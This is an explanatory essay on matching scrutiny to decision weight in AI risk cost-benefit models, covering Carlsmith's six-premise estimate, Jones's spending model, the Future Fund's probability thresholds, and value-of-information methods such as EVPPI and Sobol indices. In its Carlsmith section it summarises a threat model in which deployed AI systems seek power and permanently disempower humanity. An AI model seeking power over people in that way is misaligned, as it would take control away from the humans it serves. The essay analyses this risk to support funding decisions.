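# Matching scrutiny to decision weight for the key numbers in AI risk arguments

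## The numbers that AI risk decisions rest on

Some researchers think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction, and funders, governments and AI laboratories have to decide how much to do about it. Many of them use numerical estimates of how likely the catastrophe is and what it would be worth to make it less likely. A model takes some of these numbers as inputs, called parameters, and calculates an output such as a probability or a recommended budget. Some organisations follow the output closely. For example, Rethink Priorities, a research group, runs a fund that divides donations among other funds according to a cost-effectiveness model.

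A number is load-bearing if some plausible value of it would change the decision. Many parameters can be wrong by a fair amount without changing what anybody should do. Ideally, load-bearing numbers would get the most scrutiny, meaning checks by people independent of those who produced them. Often they don't, because people focus on the headline probability of catastrophe while the decision depends on a less visible input.

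For example, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) multiplies three numbers. The first is the chance that AI kills everyone, which he puts at 1%. The second is the value of an average American's remaining life, about 180 times what that person consumes in a year. The third is the effectiveness of spending, 0.01, which means that if everyone spent 1% more on reducing the risk, the probability of extinction would fall by 0.01% of its current value. The product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so it could make sense to spend at least 1.8% of GDP.

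Divide any of the three by ten and the answer falls about tenfold, so an error in one does as much damage as the same error in another. The evidence behind them is very uneven. For the risk, Jones can point to a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, and for the value of life to figures that US agencies use when they write safety rules. For effectiveness he writes that "it seems plausible". He is open about this. His full model tries a wide range of values, and his abstract makes the result depend on "the effectiveness of such investment". But a headline has no room for that clause. A forum post about the paper by Impatient_Longtermist (2025), *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, gives the conclusion as 1–8% of GDP a year, or roughly $290 billion to $1.5 trillion for the United States. (Three OOMs, or orders of magnitude, is a factor of a thousand.)

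Economists are still working on the same unknown. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites a paper on pacing AI "under Uncertain Safety Productivity", which is much the same input.

Jones estimates what a reduction in risk is worth, while other calculations estimate how large the risk is.

### Carlsmith's six steps

In April 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, broke the case for worrying about AI into premises and put a probability on each. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, and that make and carry out plans with a reasonably accurate picture of what having power would get them. Carlsmith calls these advanced, planning, strategically aware (APS) systems. The worry is that an APS system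 with the wrong objectives would have a reason to gain and keep power over people, since power helps with almost any objective.

Each of his probabilities is the chance that a premise is true if all the earlier premises are true. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the chance that all the premises are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, if the premises above hold | Running product |
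|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
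| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An existential catastrophe here means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which people could in principle survive. Carlsmith rounded the total to 5%.

In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate was now above 10%, but he gave no new figures for the premises. Raising the first, second, fourth or sixth premise alone to 100% would leave the product below 8%. Only the third or the fifth could have brought it above 10% alone, and either would have had to rise from 40% to about 78%. Several premises could also have changed together. So for someone whose decision changes at 10%, revising the third or fifth premise alone could change the decision, while it hardly matters whether the sixth is 95% or 99%.

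The amount of argument behind each figure also varies. Carlsmith concentrated on the second to fifth premises, which together have the most influence on the final estimate. His 65% for the first premise comes from his own forecast of AI progress, which the report does not discuss. He gives the last premise 95% but writes that he hasn't "thought about this one very much". He also warned that most of the people he discusses the subject with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it, and that this probably biases his judgement in ways he can't fully correct.

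All of these figures are now out of date. The first premise is a forecast of AI progress made in early 2021, before the systems that people now use as agents existed, and Carlsmith doubled his total within about a year. He invited readers to put in their own numbers, and the six-step form is still useful for that.

### Ranges, simulation and structure

Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise is a point estimate, a single figure for an unknown quantity. A distribution instead assigns a weight to each of many possible values. The difference matters here because the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40% when Carlsmith put low-end and high-end figures into his premises. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% "depending on my mood".

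Monte Carlo simulation is the usual way to carry uncertainty about the inputs through to the output. A computer draws one value for each parameter from that parameter's distribution, runs the model, records the result and repeats this thousands or millions of times. The recorded results form a distribution for the output. Carlsmith tried a rough version and got a narrower range than 1–40%, as one would expect, because six separate draws rarely all come out high. He added that this sort of sampling misses certain correlations. Someone who has underestimated how hard it is to control an AI system's objectives has probably erred in the same direction on the third, fourth and fifth premises. Drawing the three independently understates how likely that shared error is, so some of the narrowing may be an artefact.

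Jones ran his spending model 10 million times. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in 33.1% of the runs, which a reader would not guess from the average alone. The average is also not quite a recommendation, because each run finds the best choice for someone who knows every parameter in that run, and a real government has to pick one budget without knowing them.

A simulation varies a model's parameters but not its structure, which is the choice of quantities and how they combine. Carlsmith's model is a single chain of six premises. He notes that a catastrophe could happen without all six being true, for instance if someone built APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, and he would add a percentage point or two for such cases. More accurate numbers for the six premises would still not account for these cases, because the chain doesn't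 include them.

He also recast the argument as three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is 4.6%, close to his original estimate. The two estimates are not independent, because he chose both sets of figures, tried to keep them consistent, and admitted that he had got used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

### Thresholds and the Future Fund

A decision threshold is the value at which the best option changes. Suppose a grantmaker would pay for AI safety work if the risk were 10% and for something else if it were 2%. The threshold lies between those two values, so evidence that lowers the estimate from 30% to 20% would not change the grant.

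In September 2022 the Future Fund, a large philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said in advance which probabilities would change its plans. It announced a prize contest that offered money to anyone who could change its mind about AI (Future Fund, 2022). The fund said its interest in AI rested on difficult judgement calls that others had "inadequately scrutinized", and that a change of view would affect how it allocated "hundreds of millions of dollars (or more)". In the table, AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can cheaply do any job a human can.

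| Proposition | Fund's position | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity goes extinct or drastically curtails its potential through loss of control of AGI | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI arrives by January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI arrives by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |

A published analysis that moved one of these probabilities to a threshold would earn $500,000. Moving either probability below 3% or above 75% would earn $1.5 million. The starting probabilities were the personal betting odds of Beckstead, who wrote the announcement. He said he found Carlsmith's estimates reasonable, though perhaps somewhat low overall.

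Carlsmith's 5% can't be compared directly with the fund's lower threshold of 7%, to which the fund attached half a million dollars. The fund's figure assumes that AGI arrives, while Carlsmith's includes a 35% chance that APS systems don't become feasible by 2070. Dividing 5.1% by 65% removes that chance and gives about 7.9%, just above the threshold. The conversion is rough, because APS systems and AGI are defined differently and Carlsmith counted only catastrophes before 2070. The fund set no end date, which would push a comparable figure up.

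Commenters on the Future Fund announcement pointed out what the table left out. MichaelDickens wrote that moving the risk from 15% to 1.5% would be very hard, but that changing the fund's estimate of the total cost of solving alignment by a factor of ten looked much easier and would have the same effect on the cost-effectiveness of AI work. (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the objectives their developers intend.) He added that if the scarce resource is experienced grantmakers' time, a tenfold fall in cost would improve cost-effectiveness by less than tenfold. weeatquince also listed tractability among the arguments that the prizes seemed to exclude. Beckstead answered that the fund had started with something it could "communicate and judge relatively cleanly". That is a fair reason for a contest organiser to give, and it also explains well why the headline probability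 gets the scrutiny.

Models can also produce thresholds. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) ask how high a probability of doom a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for the benefits of transformative AI. They assume moderate risk aversion, a 3% annual discount rate and AI that raises economic growth to 30% a year. If the danger is a single extinction risk at the moment of AI takeover, the planner should go ahead only when the probability is below 0.28%. If that is right, it makes no difference to this choice whether the risk is 2% or 40%, since both are far above the threshold. People who disagree about those two figures would do better to debate the assumptions behind the threshold.

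Some decisions change gradually, as when a funder splits a budget between two scenarios and adjusts the split a little with each new piece of evidence. Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting on the Future Fund contest, argued that small updates are worth very little even in these cases, because the value of an update grows with roughly the square of its size. For example, suppose a funder thinks two scenarios are equally likely, and returns to spending in each are logarithmic, so that every doubling of the money adds the same benefit. The best split then matches the probabilities. If new evidence changes them from 50/50 to 51/49, the funder reallocates 1% of the budget and spends that 1% slightly better. A change to 60/40 reallocates ten times as much money, with about ten times the improvement on each dollar, so it is worth about a hundred times as much.

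Nobody will find out what the fund would have done at an estimate of 7%, because FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022 and the fund's team resigned. Beckstead added a note that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid, and Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a smaller replacement contest. The announcement had also never specified where the money would go instead if the estimate crossed a threshold.

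### Naming the decision and listing the inputs

An analyst should start by asking who is deciding, what the options are, and at what value of the output a different option would become the better choice. Without those answers, nobody can tell which parameters affect the decision, because the same parameter may settle one person's choice and be irrelevant to another's. For example, the 65% on Carlsmith's first premise matters a good deal to a funder choosing between AI and pandemics, but much less to a laboratory that already has a powerful system and is deciding whether to release it.

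The next step is to list every input, including the implicit ones, which have no number beside them because the author built them into the wording or the equations. Implicit inputs are easiest to see by comparing several calculations.

| Input | Carlsmith | Jones | Future Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Catastrophe by 2070 | One-time risk after 10 years (5 to 20 in the simulations) | AGI by 2070, no end date for the catastrophe |
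| What counts as catastrophe | Permanent loss of power by nearly all humans | Extinction | Extinction or a drastic loss of potential, through loss of control |
| Does the AI arrive? | 65% likely | Assumed | Assumed |
| Safety effort behind the risk figure | Whatever the world is likely to do | None | Not stated |
| Can safety work raise the risk? | Not addressed | No | Not addressed |

The time horizon alone can greatly change the answer. In Jones's model, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year if the danger is ten years off and 10.2% if it is twenty years off, even though the probability of extinction without any spending is the same in both cases.

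As the row on safety effort shows, the estimates assume different amounts of it, so using a number from one calculation in another is risky. Jones's 1% is the risk if nobody spends anything on mitigation, while Carlsmith's 5% already allows for warning shots, regulation and decades of alignment research. An analyst who puts Carlsmith's 5% into Jones's spending model is treating the risk that remains after a lot of work as the risk before any work, and so will understate what the work is worth.

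Jones models extinction risk as falling with spending and draws the effectiveness parameters from ranges that start at zero, so spending never makes matters worse in any of his 10 million runs. But safety research could increase the risk by speeding up the development of dangerous systems or making a flawed system look safe enough to deploy. Growiec and Prettner make a stronger assumption when they calculate what society should pay to avoid doom. They compare risky AI with a world in which a good outcome is certain and costs a share of consumption every year. Their planner would give up at least 10% of consumption to remove even a 1% risk, but that is the price of guaranteed success. Their conclusion that underinvestment in safety is "colossal" needs a different figure, the amount worth paying for research that may fail.

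Another unstated input is more basic. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that economic models of this type, including Jones's, assume a misaligned superintelligence will harm humans and do not examine its incentives to help or harm them. Carlsmith at least put a figure on a related question, in his sixth premise, and a reader who disagrees can change it. An analyst can do the same for every unstated input by writing down the value the model implies, such as "probability that spending raises the risk: 0%", and varying it like any other parameter.

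## Calculating how much each number matters to a decision

A model usually has too many inputs, including implicit ones, for anyone to check them all. Several methods can rank the inputs by importance, but they often produce different rankings because they measure different things.

An invented example illustrates the differences. A funder can pay for an AI safety programme worth 1000 × p × e, where p is the probability of a catastrophe, e is the programme's effectiveness (the share of the risk that it removes), and 1000 is the value of avoiding the catastrophe, in arbitrary units. p is either 5% or 15%, and e is either 0 or 0.2. The two values of each input are equally likely and the inputs are independent, so each of the four combinations has a probability of 25%.

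| Programme's value | e = 0 | e = 0.2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 5% | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| p = 15% | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| Average | 0 | 20 | 10 |

The funder could instead spend the money on something certain to be worth 8. The programme is worth 10 on average, so a funder who wants the highest expected value and can't learn more should choose it, even though it has a 50% chance of achieving nothing.

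### One-at-a-time variation and tornado charts

The simplest method is to move one input from a low value to a high one while keeping the others at their central values:

swing of an input = output with the input high − output with the input low

A tornado chart shows each swing as a horizontal bar, with the longest at the top. In the example, the programme's value rises from 5 to 15 when p moves from 5% to 15% and e stays at its mean of 0.1. The value rises from 0 to 20 when e moves from 0 to 0.2 and p stays at 10%, so the bar for e is twice as long.

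A tornado chart takes only a range for each input and a handful of model runs. But its bars don't show how likely the extreme values are, and they depend on where the analyst fixes the other inputs. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, illustrate this with a model of the strokes that halving air pollution from transport would prevent. With every input at its point estimate, the model gives 329 strokes a year. Averaging over the uncertainty in the inputs gives 375, because the model is nonlinear. A tornado chart built around the point estimates is therefore centred on 329 instead of the expected value of 375.

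A long bar also doesn't mean the input affects the decision. If the funder's alternative were worth 4, the bar for p would still run from 5 to 15, but the programme would be the better choice at every point on it. *Efficient Estimation of the Value of Information in Monte Carlo Models* (2013) notes that such cases are common.

Short bars can mislead too. Suppose the alternative is worth 22. The programme is worth 30 if both inputs are high, which has a 25% chance. But the bar for e stops at 20 and the bar for p at 15, so the alternative always looks better on the chart.

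Varying one input at a time is still the right method for some tasks. *Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters for Model Updating* (Glynn, Griffin and colleagues, 2024) recommends it for adapting a health model to show results for different social groups. The analyst expects the inputs to differ between groups and wants to know how strongly the output responds, however uncertain the original values were. Much the same is true for an analyst who applies an AI risk model built for one country or decade to another.

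### Distance to a threshold

An analyst can also ask how far an input would have to move before another option became the better choice:

distance = | central value of the input − value at which the two options tie |

With e at 0.1 and the alternative worth 8, the options tie when p is 8%. With p at 10%, they tie when e is 0.08. Either input has to fall by a fifth to produce a tie, so this measure doesn't show which matters more. The same is true of any model that only multiplies its inputs, such as Jones's three-number calculation.

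Giving each input a probability distribution helps a little, because the analyst can then calculate the chance that learning its true value would change the decision. In the example this chance is 50% for both inputs, since the funder would switch to the alternative on learning that e is 0 or that p is 5%. But the two switches aren't equally valuable. If e is 0, the programme is worth nothing, so switching to the alternative, which is worth 8, gains 8. If p is 5%, the programme is still worth 5 on average, so switching gains only 3.

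James Felli and Gordon Hazen made this objection to the sensitivity analyses that medical researchers were publishing in the 1990s. In *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information* (1998), they argued that the existing measures track only how likely the decision is to change and don't account for how much better the new decision would be. The improvement is often small, so an analyst who uses these measures can conclude that a decision depends heavily on a number when getting that number wrong would make the outcome only slightly worse.

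Felli and Hazen tested this in *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis* (1999), using a published comparison of treatments for a throat cancer. The best treatment, surgery followed by radiation, gave 108 extra quality-adjusted weeks of life. The original researchers had used thresholds to judge the choice sensitive to five inputs. Felli and Hazen calculated that learning the exact value of any one of the five would improve the expected result by less than 1.2%, or about 1.3 weeks. The most valuable single input to learn was the chance of disease-free survival after radiation, which the original researchers hadn't flagged.

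Felli and Hazen had to choose the probability distributions themselves, from the ranges in the original paper, and left it to the decision-maker to say how many weeks would be significant. Their general point, that an analyst should ask "How likely and with what effect?", doesn't depend on those choices.

Ranking inputs by how often learning them would change the choice can give the opposite order from ranking them by how much learning them is worth. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example with three protective systems that differ in cost and strength. Learning the typical load on the system would change the choice 37% of the time and is worth €336,000. Learning the strength of the cheapest system would change it 36% of the time but is worth €459,000.

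### Sobol indices

Variance is the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean. A Sobol index is the share of the output's variance that learning one input would remove on average. If Y is the output and xᵢ the input, then

Sᵢ = Var( E[Y | xᵢ] ) / Var(Y)

where E[Y | xᵢ] is the average output once xᵢ is known. The funder's programme is worth 0, 0, 10 or 30, with a mean of 10, so its variance is (100 + 100 + 0 + 400) / 4 = 150. Once e is known, the average is 0 or 20, and those two values have a variance of 100. The Sobol index of e is therefore 100/150, or 0.67. Once p is known, the average is 5 or 15, which gives a variance of 25 and an index of 0.17.

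The remaining 0.17 of the variance comes from the interaction between the inputs, because the risk makes no difference to the programme's value if effectiveness is 0 but a large difference if effectiveness is 0.2.

Sobol indices account for how uncertain each input is, and they work for nonlinear models, but they can take many model runs. *Sensitivity analysis from a single input/output sample* (2023) explains that one common method of estimating a full set of these indices takes one more batch of runs than there are inputs. A model with 20 inputs and batches of 1,000 therefore needs 21,000 runs, which is trivial for a spreadsheet-sized model of AI risk.

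The more serious limitation is that the formula does not include the decision. Both indices stay the same whether the funder's alternative is worth 8, 4 or 400. Sobol indices are useful for explaining why a forecast is uncertain. MUCM's *Decision-based Sensitivity Analysis*, part of an online guide to uncertainty in computer models, calls variance-based measures a natural way to think about sensitivity when there is no explicit decision.

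### The value of perfect information

Information can improve a decision only by changing it. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is how much better the funder would do, on average, by learning every input before choosing. Write V(a, x) for the value of option a when the inputs are x, and maxₐ for the highest value among the options. Then

EVPI = E[ maxₐ V(a, x) ] − maxₐ E[ V(a, x) ]

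The first term is the average payoff to someone who sees the inputs before choosing, and the second is the average payoff to someone who has to pick the option with the best average. In the example, a fully informed funder would choose the alternative in the two cases where the programme is worth 0, and the programme in the cases where it is worth 10 or 30, for an average of (8 + 8 + 10 + 30) / 4 = 14. Without information the funder gets an average of 10, so the EVPI is 4.

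The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the same gain from learning only one input, or one group of inputs:

EVPPI(xᵢ) = E[ maxₐ E[ V(a, x) | xᵢ ] ] − maxₐ E[ V(a, x) ]

The funder learns xᵢ, averages over everything still unknown, and then chooses. If e is 0, the funder takes the alternative and gets 8. If e is 0.2, the funder takes the programme and gets 20 on average. The mean of 8 and 20 is 14, so the EVPPI for e is 4, which equals the value of learning everything. If p is 5%, the funder takes the alternative and gets 8. If p is 15%, the funder takes the programme and gets 15 on average. The mean is 11.5, so the EVPPI for p is 1.5.

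Felli and Hazen, who use the name EVPI for single inputs as well, point out that the figure equals the chance that the decision changes times the average gain when it does. For e that is 50% × 8 = 4, and for p it is 50% × 3 = 1.5.

Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou (2021), in *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity*, apply the same idea to the choice between leaving a structure alone and strengthening it. In their example, failure would cost 100 million and strengthening costs 1 million, so strengthening is worthwhile only if the probability of failure is above 1%. The estimated probability is 0.74%, so the owner should do nothing. A test showing that the structure is stronger than expected would be worth nothing, because it wouldn't change the decision, but a test that raised the probability to 3% would lead the owner to strengthen the structure and would be worth 100 million × 3% − 1 million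 = 2 million.

The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is measured in the same units as the decision's payoffs, so a funder can compare it with the cost of investigating the number. It is an upper limit on the value of a study or review, since real ones can be wrong. It also grows with the amount at stake, so the same number can be worth a large review to a government and no review to a small donor.

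EVPI can include the value of information that nobody could ever obtain. In the example with three protective systems, Straub and colleagues get an EVPI of €2.3 million if the owner could foresee the highest load that will ever occur, but only €0.92 million for learning everything that research could in principle reveal. The funder's EVPI of 4 is of the second kind, because it is the value of learning the probability of a catastrophe, not whether one will happen. On average there is a 1% chance that the catastrophe would happen without the programme and that the programme would stop it. A funder who could foresee whether this would be the case would get 1000 if so and 8 otherwise, or 17.92 on average, which gives an EVPI of 7.92. Almost half of that is the value of foresight that no research could provide.

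### When the rankings agree

Sometimes the person who commissions a model has no options to choose between and only wants the best estimate of some quantity. Value of information still applies if one treats the choice of estimate as the decision and squared error as the loss.

The best estimate of Y is then its mean, and the expected loss is the variance of Y. After learning xᵢ, the best estimate is the new mean, and the expected loss is whatever variance remains. So

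EVPPI(xᵢ) = Var(Y) − E[ Var(Y | xᵢ) ] = Var( E[Y | xᵢ] )

When the only task is to estimate a quantity and the loss is squared error, learning every input would reduce the loss to zero, so the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) equals the quantity's variance. Dividing an input's expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) by the EVPI gives its Sobol index, so EVPPI and the Sobol index always rank the inputs in the same order.

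For a choice between options they can differ, as the example shows when the alternative's value changes.

| Alternative worth | Best choice without information | EVPI | EVPPI for e | EVPPI for p | Sobol index of e | Sobol index of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Programme | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 8 | Programme | 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 12 | Alternative | 4.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
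| 22 | Alternative | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

A rise in p from 5% to 15% triples the programme's average value, from 5 to 15. But if the alternative is worth 4, learning p is worth nothing, because the programme beats the alternative either way. A better forecast of the risk would only give the funder a more accurate valuation of a programme it was going to fund anyway.

Straub and colleagues found the same pattern in a study of whether to build a flood basin on the Danube in Bavaria. The results come from an intermediate version of their model, with 14 uncertain inputs. At a discount rate of 2% a year, the basin's expected benefit exceeds its cost by about €6.8 million. Learning the size of the indirect damage from floods is worth up to €215,000, and this input has a Sobol index of 0.34. At a discount rate of 1%, the expected net benefit rises to €27.7 million and the information value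 of every input falls to roughly zero, but the Sobol indices stay the same.

The other case is a choice between three Swiss sites for burying nuclear waste, judged only by the probability that erosion will expose the waste within a million years. The rate of uplift, or how fast the rock is rising, has a large Sobol index at every site, but its information value is zero because the same site is best at every plausible rate. No input to the model has any information value for this choice, so there is good reason to stop collecting data for it. The rate of uplift could still matter a great deal to the separate decision of whether even the best site is safe enough.

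Sobol indices are usually a better guide for decisions that change gradually. When Straub and colleagues let the owner of a protective system choose any strength instead of one of three, both methods ranked the inputs in the same order. This is because losses in such decisions behave much like squared error, as Cotton-Barratt's argument about small updates implies. So a government setting a safety budget could reasonably start with Sobol indices, if it calculates them for the best level of spending rather than the probability of catastrophe.

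### Inputs that matter only in combination

EVPPIs don't add up the way shares of variance do. With the alternative worth 8, the EVPPIs for e and p sum to 5.5, but learning both is worth only 4. Once the funder knows e, learning p adds nothing, because if e is 0 the alternative is better whatever the risk, and if e is 0.2 the programme is worth at least 10.

If the alternative is worth 22, the values of learning each number separately add up to less than the value of learning both. Learning that effectiveness is high raises the programme's average value only to 20, and learning that the risk is high raises it only to 15, so neither fact alone would change the decision. There is a 25% chance that learning both would show the programme to be worth 30, which is 8 more than the alternative, so learning both is worth 2.

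Glynn and colleagues found a case like this in an illustrative model of breast cancer treatment with 21 uncertain inputs. Learning the effect of more intensive treatment was worth 0.36 years of healthy life annually across all patients, and learning the effect of a new technique was worth 0.19. Learning both was worth 2.41. Every other input had an EVPPI of zero by itself, but adding the right third input to the pair brought the combined value close to the full EVPI of 3.37.

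They propose a ranking procedure that allows for this. The analyst puts the input with the highest EVPPI first, then finds the input that adds most to it, then the one that adds most to those two, and continues until the gains reach zero. However, this procedure can miss inputs that matter only in combination. In the example with the alternative worth 22, both inputs have an EVPPI of zero on their own, so an analyst might stop there. Calculating the EVPI first is safer. If it is well above zero and every single EVPPI is zero, the analyst should try pairs, including pairs of inputs that different specialists normally study separately, as is probably the case with risk and effectiveness.

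### Computing EVPPI

EVPI is easy to calculate from a Monte Carlo simulation. The analyst records the value of the best option in each run, averages these values over all the runs, and subtracts the highest average value that any single option achieves.

EVPPI is harder to calculate because it has one average inside another. The direct method, nested simulation, draws a value for the parameter of interest and holds it fixed while drawing all the other inputs many times. It averages each option's value over those draws and records the highest average. It repeats this for many other values of the parameter, averages the recorded results, and subtracts the value of the best option without information. With 1,000 values of the parameter and 1,000 draws of the other inputs for each, this takes a million model runs per parameter.

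Madan, Ades and colleagues (2014), in *Strategies for Efficient Computation of the Expected Value of Partial Perfect Information*, list three problems with this method: it is slow, it can go wrong when inputs are correlated, and it gives answers that are too high when there are too few inner draws. The last problem is easy to overlook. Suppose two options are equally good whatever the parameter turns out to be. With few inner draws, their averages will differ by chance, and the calculation will always take the higher one, so learning the parameter will appear to have some value even though it could not improve the decision.

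The analyst can skip the inner simulation if an option's value is a product of independent inputs, or a sum of such products, and instead replace every input except the one of interest with its mean. The calculation for the funder used this shortcut. With e at its mean, the programme is worth 1000 × p × 0.1, or 100p, which gives 5 and 15. The shortcut wouldn't be safe for Carlsmith's premises, because he thinks errors in several of them probably go in the same direction.

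For everything else there is a regression method, which Mark Strong, Jeremy Oakley and Alan Brennan published in 2014. It needs only one ordinary Monte Carlo sample, which most modellers have already produced:

1. Run the simulation once, and record the inputs and the value of every option in each run.
2. For each option, fit a smooth curve that predicts its value from the parameter of interest alone.
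3. In each run, read the predicted value of every option from the curves and keep the highest.
4. Average these highest values, and subtract the highest of the options' overall averages.

This works because the scatter around a curve comes from all the other inputs. The curve's height at a given value of the parameter estimates the option's average value once that parameter is known, which is the same quantity the inner simulation estimated. In the funder's example, e takes only two values, so the programme's "curve" is two averages, 0 and 20. Taking the larger of each average and the alternative's 8 gives 8 and 20, whose mean is 14. Subtracting the programme's overall average of 10 gives 4 again.

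The curve has to be flexible, but not so flexible that it follows individual runs. Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio (2017), in *A Review of Methods for Analysis of the Expected Value of Information*, describe a related method in which the analyst sorts the runs by the parameter, cuts the list into groups and averages within each group. The estimated EVPPI is near zero with too few groups and approaches the EVPI with too many, because a group containing a single run reflects all the inputs in that run, not just the parameter of interest. As a partial safeguard, Straub and colleagues suggest using the curves only to pick the best option in each run, then averaging the values the model gave for those options.

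Heath and colleagues compared the available methods and judged regression the best for accuracy, speed and ease of use. Free software does most of the calculation. Jackson and colleagues supply a package called voi for the R programming language, and the University of Sheffield's *Sheffield Accelerated Value of Information* (2014) is a website where users upload a sample and get results in seconds. Groups of parameters need more care than single ones. The voi package switches to a different kind of regression for groups of five or more, according to *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*. Jackson and colleagues needed more than 5,000 runs to get reliable results for groups in their example.

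### Asteroids, nuclear war and stored food

*Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) applies value-of-information analysis to global catastrophic risks (GCRs), catastrophes that could destroy civilisation. It compares two ways to reduce them. Tracking asteroids and deflecting any that threaten the Earth would cost $7.5 billion. Storing a year's food for everyone alive would cost $1,800 billion. Tracking helps only against asteroids that telescopes can easily see, while stored food would also help after a nuclear war or a collision with a dark comet.

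The inputs are rough, and Barrett presents the model only as an illustration. Barrett assumes that the annual probability of a catastrophic nuclear war is between 0 and 0.1%, with 0.01% most likely, and that each measure removes between 10% and 90% of the risks it targets, with every value in that range equally likely.

Barrett didn't want to put a price on the end of civilisation, for which published figures run from $10 billion to infinity. He therefore ranks the options by how much they reduce the probability of catastrophe per dollar, and defines the value of research as the most a funder could pay for it and still get as much risk reduction per dollar as without it:

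value = E[ cost before × (risk reduction after / risk reduction before) − cost after ]

"Before" and "after" refer to the best option before and after the research.

| | With nuclear war | Without nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Better option on average | Stored food | Asteroid tracking |
| Chance that the other option is really better | 20% | 0.1% |
| Value of perfect information | $2 billion | $400 million |

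Research is worth $400 million despite having only one chance in a thousand of changing the choice, probably because the stockpile is so large. Under Barrett's formula, a run in which stored food is 20% more cost-effective than tracking contributes 20% of $1,800 billion, or $360 billion. One such run in a thousand adds $360 million to the average. Barrett used 10,000 runs, so about ten of them may account for nearly the whole figure, which would make it very imprecise. The formula also assumes that the funder could spend $1,800 billion. Barrett notes that the formula can give research a positive value even when the best option stays the same. Ordinary EVPI never does this, so his results aren't comparable with EVPIs from other models.

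The more reliable result is that adding nuclear war to the model reverses the choice. Research on asteroids alone, however precise, couldn't have revealed this. Barrett uses the example to argue for studying the major risks together. It also shows that calculating the value of information within a model of a single risk can be misleading.

### The objection that the distributions are invented

All of these calculations except the first two need a probability distribution for every input. A hospital can base one on patient records, but there are no comparable records for the effectiveness of AI safety spending, so the analyst has to make the distribution up. One can object that an EVPPI calculated from it is also made up.

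The objection is strong, because an analyst who is overconfident about a number can calculate that nobody needs to check it. Suppose the funder's analyst is sure about effectiveness and says e is either 0.09 or 0.11, instead of 0 or 0.2. The mean is still 0.1, so the programme is still worth 10 on average. But once e is known, the programme is worth either 9 or 11. Both are more than 8, so the EVPPI for e falls from 4 to 0. The EVPPI for p remains at 1.5, so p moves to the top of the ranking.

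Straub and colleagues see no reason to use probabilities only for randomness and not for gaps in knowledge, as some researchers would, since a probability can express a degree of belief. Felli and Hazen count it as an advantage that the method makes people state their beliefs early. A funder has such beliefs even without writing them down. Anyone who thinks the risk is about 10% and chooses the programme over an alternative worth 8 is already acting as if the programme's average effectiveness were more than 0.08.

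Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, praised Jones's paper for tackling an important problem despite a lack of data. The problem's importance is a good reason to attempt the calculation, but it doesn't make the answer more reliable.

The ranking often depends only on a rough feature of the distribution, which people can agree on even when they disagree about the details. Suppose e is equally likely to be 0.1 − d or 0.1 + d. Its EVPPI is zero until d reaches 0.02 and 50d − 1 after that, so it exceeds 1.5, the EVPPI of p, once d is above 0.05. Two reviewers who both think effectiveness could easily be as low as 0.05 or as high as 0.15 can therefore agree to check it before risk, even if they disagree about whether it could be zero.

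The size of the EVPPI is much less robust than the ranking. Doubling d from 0.05 to 0.1 raises the EVPPI from 1.5 to 4, so a funder should try several distributions before using it to set a research budget.

Barrett's proposal for a large model follows the same logic. The analyst starts with wide ranges for every risk and option, calculates the value of information, improves the estimates where that value is highest, and repeats. Starting wide is sensible because a range that is too narrow can leave a number that matters to the decision unchecked. In the funder's example, widening the range of e around the same mean can only raise its EVPPI, so the risk in making it too wide is that a reviewer may waste some time checking it.

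## What models of AI safety spending depend on

The quick multiplication that gave 1.8% of GDP used a single number for the effectiveness of spending. Jones's full model replaces it with two numbers, the share of the risk that spending could ever remove and how fast spending removes it. Changing either one can turn his recommendation from a large budget into no budget, and there seems to be no measured value for either.

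### The risk function

Suppose a society spends a share x of its GDP on safety every year until the danger arrives. In Jones's model the probability of extinction is then

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−ax), where a = −T ln(1 − ξ)

Here δ₀ is the probability if nobody spends anything, and φ is the share of it that unlimited spending would remove. The rest, (1 − φ)δ₀, remains however much is spent. T is the number of years until the danger arrives, and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate.

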